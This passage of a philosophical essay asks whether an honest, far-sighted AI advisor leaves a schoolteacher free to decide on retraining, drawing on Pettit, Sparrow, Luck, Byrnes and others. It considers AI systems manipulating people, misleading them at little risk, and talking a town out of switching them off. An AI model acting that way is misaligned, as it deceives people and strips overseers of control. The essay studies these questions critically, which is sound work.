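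Christiano accepted that the AI would push people's values around, and said the goal was for it to do so in the way the user wants. That seems reasonable for someone who has views about how he would like to change. The billionaire has hardly any, so, as the other commenter pointed out, the AI's own tendencies largely determine how his values change. Those tendencies come from whoever built it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that superintelligent advisors could be sycophantic and confirm what users already believe, or disagreeable and encourage them to question it. The norms developers set early on for AI systems' character could therefore substantially affect what people eventually decide.

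Another suggestion in the same discussion was that the AI should tell the billionaire all the ways it could convince him and ask which he would endorse. This is more promising than it may look, because many people who have no settled view about charities do have one about sales pitches. The approach fails when his views about persuasion are as vague as his views about charity.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

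The answer to a factual question can also depend on what people are told. The textbook example, from the sociologist Robert Merton, is a sound bank that fails because people hear it is about to fail and withdraw their money. If the teacher asks how likely she is to finish the electrician's course, the answer depends partly on her confidence, which depends on what the advisor tells her.

Let *f*(*p*) be the chance she would have after hearing the forecast *p*. The forecast is accurate only if *p* = *f*(*p*). Perhaps, if she hears 90%, she studies steadily and does have a 90% chance. If she hears 20%, she loses heart in the first difficult month, and her chance is 20%. If she hears 60%, her chance turns out to be 75%, so an honest advisor can't say 60%. But it can say either 20% or 90%, because either forecast would be accurate once she heard it.

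If *f* is continuous, so that small changes in the forecast make only small changes in her chances, at least one accurate forecast must exist. The graph of *f* starts at or above the diagonal line *f*(*p*) = *p* and ends at or below it, so it has to meet the line somewhere, and the forecast at that point is accurate. The graph may meet the line more than once, in which case the advisor has to choose which of several accurate forecasts to announce, on some basis other than accuracy.

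With the course, the choice is easy, and most people would be glad to hear 90%. It is harder if she asks where she will be happiest. Perhaps she would settle into either teaching or the new trade, whichever the advisor predicted, and be equally content. An advisor could avoid the problem by forecasting what would happen if nobody heard the forecast, which is the idea behind the "counterfactual oracles" some researchers have proposed. But this answers a slightly different question from hers, since she will hear the forecast.

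She could also do the opposite of whatever the advisor says she will do. Telling her "you will stay" or "you will leave" would then make the prediction false, so an honest advisor would have to keep it to itself. This gains her little, because the advisor can still foresee how she will respond to everything else it might tell her.

### Whether a well-understood person can be left to decide

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that even a considerate AI advisor that gives the teacher the facts can meaningfully leave the decision to her if it understands her well enough.

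Byrnes argues that people intuitively treat a person's will as a first cause, with nothing behind it. If Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the press seems to trace back to Bob's will and not Ahmed's, which is why it looks like manipulation. This intuition works tolerably well among people who can't model one another in much detail. But the better one can model somebody, he argues, the less coherent it becomes to say that they are expressing their own agency, because even their deepest desires turn out to depend on their biology and circumstances. He compares the situation to balancing a pile of rocks. The person doing it can choose not to think about where the rocks will end up, but cannot in any sense let the rocks decide.

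Byrnes doesn't expect good intentions to solve this problem. He observes that people who become good at predicting how to change others' desires mostly use that skill fully, while thinking of what they do as counsel or inspiration. An AI might do the same and sincerely believe that it never manipulates anyone.

Several commenters thought he had given up too much. One drew on control theory, in which a system aims at something if it keeps reducing the difference between that thing and the present state. A system can fit that description whatever caused its aim, so wanting something doesn't require an uncaused will.

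This reply seems right about the teacher's freedom. Byrnes was looking for a definition of manipulation robust enough to build into an AI's motives, and his argument is a good reason to expect that such a definition will be hard to find. It is a weaker reason to think that the teacher isn't deciding. Her deliberation doesn't change because somebody has modelled it, and compatibilists don't assume it was uncaused. An advisor that sees all the causes of her decision can still see that some of them, such as her memories of the classroom and what she hopes for at sixty, are much more her own than others.

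### Planned and unplanned influences

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether people act freely when somebody has arranged for them to act as they do. The best-known cases are Derk Pereboom's, which De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe along with the main replies. Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons. He responds to reasons and acts in line with his own higher-order attitudes, so he meets the usual compatibilist conditions in all four versions:

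1. Just before Plum thinks the matter over, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic. They know he will then decide to kill White, which he would not otherwise have done.
2. The neuroscientists programmed him in advance to reason in this way.
3. He grew up in an egoistic society, which gave him the same tendencies.
4. He acquired them through ordinary causes in a deterministic world, and nobody manipulated him.

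Plum doesn't seem responsible in the first case. Pereboom argues that no difference between any case and the next could make him responsible, so he isn't responsible in the fourth case either. If determinism is true, everyone is in the same situation as Plum in the fourth case.

The advisor looks somewhat like the neuroscientists in the first case. Both step in just before the decision and know what will follow, though the advisor uses true sentences instead of a button. But this argument is awkward for anyone who thinks the advisor takes away people's freedom, because if Pereboom is right and determinism is true, the teacher already lacked this kind of freedom before she asked for advice.

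The philosopher Michael McKenna argues in the opposite direction. He says we should start with the fourth case, where an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that an ordinary person in a deterministic world is responsible. Pereboom himself claims that the differences between the cases don't matter, so we should be equally open to responsibility in the first case. Defenders of this reversal often point to new parents and religious converts, who may change radically without foreseeing or controlling the change.

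Without the advisor, the teacher's decision might depend on a wet Sunday, a colleague's remark at lunch or a leaflet from the college. Nobody would say that the leaflet took away her freedom. If the advisor's opening affects her reasoning in the same way, it is hard to see why she is less free because the advisor knew what would happen. Frankfurt held more generally that how freely a person acts doesn't depend on where the conditions that led to the choice came from.

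Others think that the planning itself makes the difference. Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* summarises a prominent reply on which people are responsible only if nobody has intentionally manipulated or determined what they do. The standard test is a case with no manipulator, such as one in which a strange electromagnetic storm gives a gentle woman called Natalie a killer's values while she sleeps. She wakes, thinks it over and kills her neighbour. If Natalie isn't responsible either, the manipulator can't be the whole explanation of why manipulated people aren't responsible. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* treats such cases as the typical problem for views that focus on the manipulator. The overnight replacement of Natalie's values seems to be what matters, and an honest remark about a pension does not replace anyone's values.

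The advisor still differs from the leaflet. Deery and Nahmias point out that an intentional manipulator, unlike an ordinary cause, can secure a particular decision across a wide range of circumstances. If the teacher had been more cautious, she would have thrown the leaflet away. The advisor would have noticed her caution and begun with a different point, and she would still have left teaching. Her character would have affected only which words she heard.

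How worrying this is depends on what the advisor is trying to achieve. If it has decided that she should leave, and would have found a way to get her to leave even if she had cared far more about security, then her values make no difference to the outcome and "control" is a fair description. But if it is trying to get her to do whatever her own values favour, it would have helped her to stay had she cared more about security. Her values then do affect the outcome, probably more reliably than if her decision had been left to chance influences like the leaflet and the weather.

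### Why good teachers are a problem for the argument

Step 5 of the selection argument, that anyone who knowingly picks a person's choice controls it, must therefore be too strong. The schoolteacher does something very similar. She knows from experience that most of her class will see why a half is bigger than a third if she cuts up a cake, and that many of them won't if she starts with a number line. She cuts up the cake because of what the pupils will then conclude. If this were control that removes freedom, her pupils would lose some freedom with every good explanation, and more as she got better at her job. Doctors and friends would also take away people's freedom by explaining things well. Byrnes makes a related point about AI, which he thinks could not explain anything new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener ends up understanding it.

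A teacher's lesson that a half is bigger than a third doesn't control her pupils, because it is true whatever she would prefer and they can check it afterwards with a cake of their own. A defender of the argument could say that human teachers foresee too little for the comparison to hold, since pupils constantly surprise them. But both reasons would still hold if she could predict every pupil perfectly, and nobody would then want her to choose worse examples.

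Some of her questions to the advisor have factual answers, such as whether the local firms take on trainees in their forties. An advisor that finds the clearest way to explain the answer has not made her decision for her. The selection argument has much more force when the question is whether security should matter more to her than a craft. She has never decided that, so the advisor is choosing between versions of her that would all be satisfied with the result.

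The advisor might decline to use what it knows. Commenters on *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* suggested this in general terms. At one extreme, they imagined a superintelligence that arranges for someone to sip water at 10:04:22 and not three seconds later, because that is very slightly better. A superintelligence could instead leave many outcomes alone even though it could predict them. With the teacher, the advisor might open with whatever she happened to mention first, or toss a coin. It would still know where the conversation was going, but its own preferences would no longer explain where she ended up. Armstrong thought that the techniques he was working on could at best turn an AI's manipulation into "a random walk rather than a goal directed process". That is a real improvement for someone who objects to living by another's will, but it does less for someone who wanted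 to make the choice herself and has it settled by a coin toss.

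## The view that unchecked power removes freedom even when it is kind

In the republican tradition, which began in ancient Rome and has no connection with the American party, people are unfree if somebody else could interfere in their choices at will, even if that never happens. The coin toss would not satisfy a republican, because the advisor tosses the coin by its own decision and could go back to choosing its words whenever it liked.

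### The doorkeeper

The tradition's standard example is a slave whose kind master never gives an unwelcome order. The slave does as he pleases, but only because the master lets him. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Philip Pettit gives modern counterparts, such as a husband whose country's laws give him powers his wife lacks and an employer who can fire people at will. Either may be thoroughly benevolent, and may even wish he didn't have the power.

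Pettit builds up to this view from two rival accounts of freedom. Hobbes held that an obstacle makes a person unfree only if it stops him from doing what he wants to do. Isaiah Berlin saw that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin therefore held that freedom requires all the doors to be open, including those the person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut any of them whenever he liked, since people would then go through them only with his permission.

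Under Pettit's 1997 definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices. "Arbitrary" here means not controlled by the person subject to the power, rather than capricious. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) retells Pettit's example of a drinker who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the friend refuses to hand over the key at midnight, he is interfering on the drinker's own terms, so he does not dominate him. If the friend kept the key on his own initiative, he would dominate the drinker, even if he did it out of concern for the drinker's health. Goodwill and moral principle do not prevent domination, because the powerful person could abandon either. The check has to be external, or else an inner obstacle that makes him unable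 to interfere, as a phobia does.

The same reasoning explains how people can be free under a government that interferes with them constantly. The state does not dominate its citizens if they share control of it equally. For Pettit, this includes being able to contest its decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets. A woman who learns that the state will build a prison behind her house should have reason to think this was tough luck and not the work of officials hostile or indifferent to her.

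Nobody can be safe from every possible interference, so Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" for how much protection is enough. People have enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. This protection should cover the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for living well in a given society. Pettit lists changing one's occupation among them, so his theory is meant to protect decisions like the teacher's.

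### A friendly master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Many later writers concluded that the task was to make the computers friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, answered that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He argued that a friendly superintelligence could interfere in human choices without regard to people's interests, and that because nobody could stop it, people would be its slaves however well it treated them.

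Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". This means that a government must justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and that if it fails to convince them, something must actually check its power. The ultimate check is that they can overthrow it. Sparrow considers an AI that would ask people what they want, listen to their deliberations and then carry out their wishes, much as an executive carries out the decisions of a legislature. He sees some merit in this idea, but writers on superintelligence mostly assume that it could outwit any attempt to limit it. If they are right, the AI could stop consulting people whenever it chose.

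Sparrow also considers a machine that would never want to harm anyone. That wouldn't make people free either, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the machine could not act against their interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, and he is unsure whether something with hardwired desires would count as a genuine agent. Fixing the machine's motives could also lock in a mistaken idea of people's interests. He concludes that if AI research might produce a superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do it at all.

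### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. Anyone who wants nothing to dominate them should hope that no friendly superintelligence ever exists.
4. So people should hope that no friendly superintelligence ever exists.

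He then replaces the superintelligence with God. This God need only have at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the AI, and might never intervene in the world. Sparrow's points still apply. God's goodness gives people no control over what God does to them. God might consult them first, but they could not depose God or meet God as equals. As for hardwired desires, a perfectly good God cannot want anything immoral, yet philosophers do not usually conclude that God isn't an agent. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should apparently also hope that God does not exist.

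That is uncomfortable for people who would like there to be a God, whether or not they believe in one. Others can simply accept it. Luck avoids the conclusion by rejecting the first premise, and he supports this by comparing two possible futures. In both, humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself, slides into decadence despite the machine's efforts, and decides to attack every alien civilization that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In the first future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the second, the machine can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the machine dominates the people in it.

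Luck therefore revises the premise. He argues that people should want to be "optimally" free, meaning free but not so free that nothing could dominate them for the right reasons. The right kind of dominator would give people as much freedom as possible while still being able to interfere when that was right. Luck compares this with parenting, citing Anca Gheaus's argument that removing parents' power to dominate their children would deprive the children of adequate care and intimacy. He uses the comparison only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, not to claim that adults are like children.

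Luck says that a friendly superintelligence may well be very bad. He argues only that, if the machine were the right kind of agent, loss of freedom would not be the reason. He isn't particularly confident that the machine would be that kind of agent.

So Luck disputes that people should mind being less free, not that they would be. His example persuades partly because the harm is enormous and falls on others, whereas the teacher's retraining hurts almost nobody. By his own standard, interference has to be worth the loss of freedom. He thinks it right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette but wrong to stop one who scolds a little too harshly. A dominator of the right kind would presumably not interfere with the teacher's career.

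The example also changes if the machine can only talk. It could not stop the attack itself, so it would have to persuade humanity not to attack. It could guarantee the protection Luck wants only if people were in practice unable to resist its arguments, and a republican would object to that power.

### Whether advice is interference

Sparrow's superintelligence can act on people directly, whereas the advisor can only affect what they believe. In one respect the advisor leaves people more control than the consultation Sparrow considers, because they carry out every decision themselves. If it fails to convince them, nothing happens. This check, though apparently about as strong as Sparrow could ask for, works only when people remain unconvinced. If the advisor could persuade them every time, their ability to refuse would do little to limit its power.

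Whether the advisor dominates anyone depends on what counts as interference. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives a short list. An agent interferes in a choice by

- removing an option
- replacing it with a different one, typically by attaching a penalty
- misrepresenting it, which covers both deceiving the person and manipulating how she perceives or understands the option
- credibly threatening to do any of these.

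An offer that the person can refuse is not interference, because it only adds an option.

The list does not include giving someone a true reason and letting her weigh it. If the advisor tells the teacher about the evening course, or argues openly that she undervalues security, it does not interfere with her choice, even if it knows the argument will succeed. Choosing between honest openings isn't obviously interference either, unless it amounts to manipulating her understanding, and philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. So on Pettit's definition, ordinary good advice leaves her as free as she was.

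But a republican also has to consider what the advisor could do. It can't remove options, attach penalties or make credible threats by itself, but it could misrepresent the options if it chose to. In the scenario it never does, because it is honest, just as the kind master never gives a cruel order. If the advisor tells the truth only because it values honesty, the teacher's understanding of her own options depends on its continuing to do so. The theory therefore seems to imply that the advisor's honesty protects her no better than the master's kindness protects the slave. For the same reason, Oberman measures what a person can still guarantee by assuming that the advisor sends the worst messages it could.

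A friend could lie to the teacher too, but nobody thinks this makes every friend a master. Pettit can explain the difference because he treats domination as a matter of degree that depends partly on how difficult or risky the interference would be. A friend who lies about the evening course will look foolish as soon as the teacher rings the college. An advisor that can predict what she will check and whom she will ask could mislead her with very little risk. It has more power over her when she has fewer other good sources.

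The objection from unchecked power would not apply to an advisor that was incapable of misleading anyone for any reason, in the way that someone with a severe phobia is incapable of picking up a spider. An advisor that merely could not wish people ill might still deceive them for their own good, and Pettit counts benevolent interference as domination just as much as hostile interference.

It is harder to say whether silence counts as interference. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes an earlier remark of Pettit's in which the doorkeeper might close a door, "or jam it, or conceal it". A stranger on the bus who knows about the evening course and doesn't mention it hasn't concealed a door, but an advisor that doesn't mention it probably has if the teacher asked what her options were and relied on it to list them. The philosopher Niko Kolodny holds that interfering with someone means either invading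 their body or property or leaving them with worse choices than they are entitled to. Pettit says this isn't very different from his own view. If so, whether silence is interference depends on what the teacher is entitled to be told, and it isn't clear what anyone is entitled to hear from a superintelligence.

Pettit also requires a dominator to know about its power, because someone who has no idea that he could interfere is, strictly speaking, unable to. An AI that answered questions with no model of their effects might greatly influence people without dominating them, although the company that ran it might understand those effects and use them. The advisor, however, knows precisely what each message would do. Frankfurt's cases suggested that foreknowledge alone is harmless, but on Pettit's account it is part of what makes the advisor a potential master.

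An AI that only gives advice does better on the eyeball test. Sparrow predicts that people would pander to a superintelligence as dogs and cats work to please their owners. That is plausible if it could hurt them, but the teacher has little reason to fear a system that cannot punish her. She will probably defer to it because it knows more than she does, as she would to a good doctor. She might also flatter it in the hope of getting better help. Pettit doesn't count deference that comes from wanting someone's patronage, since the test is only about the power to interfere. An advisor whose truthfulness she could easily check might pass. Sparrow therefore goes too far in concluding that any superintelligence would be a master, including one that only talks.

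### Power that works through other people

Critics object that republicanism sets a standard of freedom that no one can meet. Simpson imagines a slave with three benevolent masters. Any two of them could overpower him together, but none could do it alone, and they have no thought of joining forces. Simpson argues that they still dominate the slave, because only their goodwill protects him. His more realistic example is a Dalit, a member of a group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well in India. Upper-caste villagers might once have lynched him for it, but everyone in the village has since come to reject caste. Simpson thinks the man is still unfree by Pettit's standards, because only the villagers' convictions restrain them. The state cannot rescue him either, because a people strong enough to keep the state in check is also strong enough to turn on any individual.

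Kolodny took up this objection in 2023, arguing that on the republican view domination is inescapable. Pettit replies that domination requires an existing agent *for* whom it is possible to interfere with someone. The possibility *that* such an agent will come to exist is only a risk, which deserves concern in proportion to its probability. On Pettit's view, villagers with no shared plan are not yet an agent.

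Lovett and Pettit had already answered Simpson along these lines in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019). A group dominates someone only if each member knows that the others would back him. Pettit's example is a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows that the rest would support him if he told a newcomer to get out. The citizens who keep a government in check are different because they act as a team with a limited set of ready-made plans, such as voting. None of these is a plan for persecuting a particular person, just as the rules of the road don't give drivers a joint plan for attacking cyclists.

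This answers the charge that everybody is always dominated, but it has an odd result. If every customer in the café is hostile but none realizes the others are too, the newcomer counts as free. Kolodny objects that the truth would probably come out. Pettit agrees, and says domination is likely to arise but has not arisen yet.

The reply does not apply to the advisor, which is already a single agent and knows what it can do. The advisor could also supply what a scattered crowd lacks by telling each person in the café what the others thought, if they trusted it. It could persuade the college that the evening course loses money, and the local firms that trainees over forty leave sooner. Everything it told them might be true, so even an advisor that could not mislead anyone would have this power.

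The teacher can ignore the advisor completely and her options will still depend on its goodwill, because her neighbours listen to it. It has little power over her if they weigh its suggestions carefully and often turn them down, but if they nearly always comply, it can take away her options almost as surely as if it could act directly. This is a large gap in the argument that people stay free because they can refuse advice, since nobody can refuse it on behalf of everyone else.

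Kolodny objects instead to being set beneath another person in a hierarchy. He thinks only natural persons can stand in this relation, so on his account the teacher could not be the advisor's inferior, or the state's. But he also says that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". People also decide what an advisor aims at, and anyone who shares Kolodny's concern would want to know who they are and whether the teacher has any say over them.

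### When the gap itself is the source of power

The usual republican remedy for domination is to change institutions. The law can take away a husband's special powers, or stop an employer from firing people at will. For an AI advisor, it might require independent inspections, a way for people to complain, and an off switch controlled by an elected body. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this remedy "loses its target" when the domination comes from a difference in ability. Restructuring oversight or replacing officials does not make the overseers any better at judging a system that far surpasses them.

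Rost uses the central bank as an example of oversight that works. Its reasoning may be hard to follow, but its leaders have to testify before the legislature, and politicians can replace them. If one check is weak, the others still work. He argues that all such checks depend on overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves. Without that ability, they couldn't follow its reasons, tell whether it had done well or know when to overrule it, and the checks would fail together. They might still have a legal right to overrule the bank, but they couldn't use it well.

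Part of this problem may be fixable. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that they could see in full and still not follow. Only the second kind makes oversight impossible in principle. He thinks it calls for new political theory, because Pettit assumed that people contesting power would have minds roughly comparable to those of the people holding it.

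Rost is writing about an AI with binding authority over a limited domain, but one of his cases suggests that his argument also applies to a system that only gives advice. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider estimates of the risk of reoffending from COMPAS, a commercial program, but not to let them determine a sentence. It also required warnings about the program's limitations. Rost thinks judges can observe this limit because the gap in ability is modest and they can still reach a judgement of their own. Research he cites found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers. If a program were almost never wrong, a judge would seldom have grounds to depart from its estimate, and the limit would have little practical effect. Rost also expects legislatures that see such a system perform well to hand it one new area after another. Each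 step would be lawful, but together they would leave the legislatures with much less to decide.

He considers the objection that his result is predetermined because he applies standards from democratic theory to something defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could meet them. He suggests that a more permissive theory might rely on constraints strong enough to prevent arbitrary interference however capable the system is, or on several systems that check one another.

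The argument probably goes too far when applied to an advisor, because people can sometimes control a power, if only crudely, without understanding it. The drinker can ask for his key back without being cleverer than his friend, and patients dismiss surgeons whose work they cannot assess. The teacher can stop consulting the advisor without finding a flaw in its reasoning, and a town could vote to switch it off for a month.

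Checks on the advisor, such as the power to switch it off, are much weaker if it can talk people out of using them. It would know more than anyone else in a debate about switching it off, and a benevolent advisor might sincerely believe that the town would suffer without it. A rule that it must stay silent during that debate would help, and ordinary officials could enforce it because they can notice that the advisor has spoken without understanding how it works. But by then most voters might have been talking to it for years, and those conversations could already have shaped their views.

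## The view that it depends on how the advice persuades

Many people think advice leaves people free if it informs them but not if it manipulates them. They think this difference matters far more than how clever or far-sighted the adviser is. Conversations change people's views all the time, and usually nobody thinks this makes them less free. A voter who changes her mind about a new bypass after seeing the traffic figures has learned something, whereas one who gives in because a canvasser made her ashamed of disagreeing has been manipulated.

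This view explains why good teaching isn't control, and it doesn't imply that the advisor is at fault for having power it never uses. But the advisor in the scenario is honest and never misleads with true statements, so it already avoids the cruder kinds of manipulation. The view is useful in the schoolteacher's case only if it distinguishes one honest way of talking to her from another.

### What manipulation is

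In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They count an influence as covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become so by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. They think the deeper harm is to the victim's autonomy, not their finances.

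Manipulation differs from both persuasion and coercion in that people who are manipulated may not understand why they acted as they did. A manager who wants her sales staff to stay late can argue that summer customers shop in the evening, or she can threaten to sack anyone who goes home. The threat leaves the staff little choice, but they know why they stayed. Jones and Bergen (2024) similarly write in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that people who have been rationally persuaded understand how and why their beliefs changed, whereas people who have been manipulated feel "played" when they look back.

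By this definition, the advisor probably manipulates the teacher if it opens with her dread of Sunday evenings because that will lead her to leave, and she doesn't know why it began there. She could hardly find out, since she can't see how the conversation would have gone with a different opening. Being swayed by whatever comes first also looks like a weakness. However, the advisor could avoid the charge of manipulation by telling her why it chose that opening.

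Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation need not be hidden, and gives examples in which the victim can see exactly what is going on. In one, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter to visit. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, a man competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, making no secret of what he wants.

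Dropping secrecy from the definition of manipulation creates a difficulty that Klenk calls the demarcation dilemma. If the daughter sees what her father is doing and willingly goes along with it, it is hard to say what he is doing wrong. If she doesn't go along willingly, the case starts to look like coercion. Something other than secrecy has to distinguish manipulation from both acceptable influence and coercion.

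On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, describes manipulation as influencing people by "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". It allows Claude to share evidence, give demonstrations and make emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It rules out bribery and techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The rival with the drinks clearly breaks this rule. The father is a harder case, because his fear is real and his daughter might reasonably take it into account.

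The teacher's dread of Sunday evenings is also real and relevant, so an advisor that mentions it first doesn't bypass her reason. But if the advisor had begun with the pension, she would have reasoned just as fully and stayed. The advisor can produce either outcome even when she thinks as carefully as she can, so the fact that she reasoned about the choice doesn't show whether her reasoning determined it.

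Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Roughly, manipulators want a certain result and don't care whether their method shows the other person any reasons for it. The father uses guilt because it works, and he would have used crime statistics if they had worked better. This account covers both open and hidden manipulation, and it explains why the daughter has a complaint even though nobody deceived or forced her.

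By this standard, a benevolent, honest advisor is close to the opposite of a manipulator, since it takes great care to show the teacher real reasons. Yet it could show her a real reason to leave and then a real reason to stay, and the order would decide what she did. All three definitions work well for identifying influence that would fail if people understood it and reasoned well. The advisor's influence might still work under both conditions, so the definitions give little basis for objecting to it.

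### Good reasons given too soon

The philosopher George Tsai argued in 2014 that even giving people good reasons can be paternalistic, meaning that it intrudes on their choices for their own good. This happens when the speaker offers the reasons because he doubts the listener can find or weigh them properly, and hearing them takes away her chance to work the matter out for herself.

Suppose the teacher has set aside the summer holidays to think about retraining. In the first week her brother, who loves her and worries about her judgement, sends her four pages of good arguments for leaving. Everything in them is true, and she agrees with most of it. Her brother hasn't bypassed her reason, but she can no longer find out whether she would have reached the same conclusion on her own by August, as she might have.

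The advisor could do this to everyone, on every subject. Its doubts about her ability would also be justified, since by assumption it finds and weighs reasons better than she does. That may make the doubts less insulting, but she has still lost the summer.

Tsai's argument has less force when she asks for the advice. People who ask an expert for reasons have already decided not to work everything out alone, and nobody thinks a doctor is paternalistic for answering a patient's question. The argument applies more naturally to advice she didn't ask for and to answers that go well beyond her question. If she asks when the evening course starts, the advisor can give her the date without adding its view of her career. Even when she does ask for advice, the advisor could ask how much of the thinking she wants to do herself.

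### Whether explanation and manipulation have a boundary

Some AI safety researchers doubt that any definition can separate explanation from manipulation. They argue that the two are the same activity and differ only at the extremes. An entirely well-meaning system explaining something important to a much less intelligent person will simplify, omit details (including some that are arguably relevant), emphasise whatever helps her understand and play down whatever would confuse her. A skilled manipulator does the same. Truthfulness does not separate them either, because the order in which true facts are presented can steer a listener.

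The only remaining difference seems to be whether the listener understands the situation better afterwards. But developers who reward a system for producing understanding give it a reason to try to produce a particular state of mind in the listener, and trying to do this is a large part of what people dislike about manipulators.

An obvious objection, which the selection argument also faced, is that the claim makes every good teacher a manipulator. Defenders answer that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, and that nobody can say whether they are right without relying on values. That is a fair point about schooling as a whole, but it does little to cast doubt on a lesson on fractions.

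There is a better reason to distrust understanding as a test, which is that more accurate beliefs can lead to a worse choice. Suppose the teacher scores her two possible careers out of ten for how satisfied she would be, and is too optimistic about both:

| | Her estimate | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 5 | 3 |
| Electrical work | 7 | 4 |

Without advice, she picks electrical work, which is the better option. If the advisor gives her excellent evidence about electrical work but says nothing about teaching, her estimate for electrical work falls from 7 to 4. Teaching still looks like a 5, so she stays in teaching. Her better understanding of her situation leads her to make the worse choice.

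An honest advisor would presumably correct both estimates. But in general it would have to correct every belief that matters to the decision, and which beliefs matter depends on what she values. The test of understanding therefore works well for questions such as whether local firms take on trainees in their forties, but much less well for deciding how much security should count.

Jones and Bergen also suspect that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, particularly when someone selects facts to support a case. They think how far the distinction holds up may be an empirical question. A blurred line can still be useful, and those who deny that a boundary exists accept that banning the extremes would help. They add that the closer a system's values are to the listener's, the less it has to gain by manipulating her. It may also be easier to specify what counts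 as explaining and forbid everything else than to list every way of manipulating people. Computer security engineers prefer this approach, called "reject by default", because nobody can list every attack in advance.

### Five ways to draw the line for an AI

In May 2026, Byrnes reviewed the technical proposals for keeping an AI to acceptable forms of persuasion and concluded that none gave him a usable definition. He wanted one precise enough to build into the motives of a future AI that learns somewhat as a brain does, and robust enough to withstand that AI's other desires. Several of his objections are that he does not know how to train such a motive. Those objections matter a great deal to an engineer, but much less to someone asking only whether the teacher chose freely.

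In 2024 the AI safety researcher Max Harms suggested comparing what a person values after the AI has acted with what they would have valued if it had done nothing. The AI would be penalised for any difference. He offered this only as a stopgap. He didn't know how to formally separate good changes from bad ones, and he admitted that his rule would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts also change what people want.

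Harms replied in the comments on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that he was talking about terminal values, the things people want for their own sake. His rule lets an AI tell him that a shop is closed, even though he will then no longer want to go there. It doesn't let the AI change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering, unless the stories counteract some other pressure on his values. Driving home the night before, he had taken a detour because an accident had closed a road, which changed his plan but not what he wanted from the evening. Byrnes then conceded that his objection might be overstated, though he still couldn't see how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

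Harms's rule would let the advisor tell the teacher about the evening course, the pension and what electricians earn, which is much of what she needs. The rule fails when she asks for help deciding whether security matters more to her than a craft, because any useful conversation about that would leave her with different values than she would have had without it. The rule protects whatever ranking she would otherwise have happened to reach, only because the advisor had no part in it. Facts and values are also hard to separate in practice. The number of former pupils who still remember her lessons is a fact, but learning it might well change how much she cares about teaching.

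A second proposal judges advice by what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Advice is counsel if it moves her towards that conclusion and manipulation if it moves her away. This allows conversations about values, which Harms's rule discourages. Byrnes thinks the proposal is worth considering but has several doubts. Unlimited time might drive a person mad, for example, and she might not like where her reflection ended. The standard also depends only on the direction of the change, so if the teacher's ideal self would leave teaching, a merciless guilt trip that got her to leave would count as counsel.

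Her reflection might not lead to any single conclusion, either. One commenter imagined a series of experiences that change how much a person cares about cats as against dogs, with each experience having half the effect of the one before. The same arithmetic works for security and craft. If the first experience moves the teacher by 1/2 in either direction, the next by 1/4 and so on, the most that all the later ones can do together is

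1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2.

Later experiences can at best cancel out the first one. Whoever chooses her first experience therefore ensures that she ends up either on the side they chose or in the middle, however long she reflects afterwards.

The commenter was explaining an Alignment Research Center idea that deals with this by consulting many possible future selves. The AI acts only if the selves who might result from all its possible actions would collectively approve. When the experiences pull equally in both directions, the average future self stays where the teacher is now, and the advisor gains little influence by choosing their order. But suppose a single powerful experience would move her a full point towards the craft, and nothing comparable would move her towards security. Giving equal weight to the futures with and without that experience would move the average half a point towards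 the craft. The result depends on the weights, which somebody has to choose.

Abram Demski, another AI researcher, would judge the process of change and not its end point. He starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which says roughly that people should trust their own future opinions:

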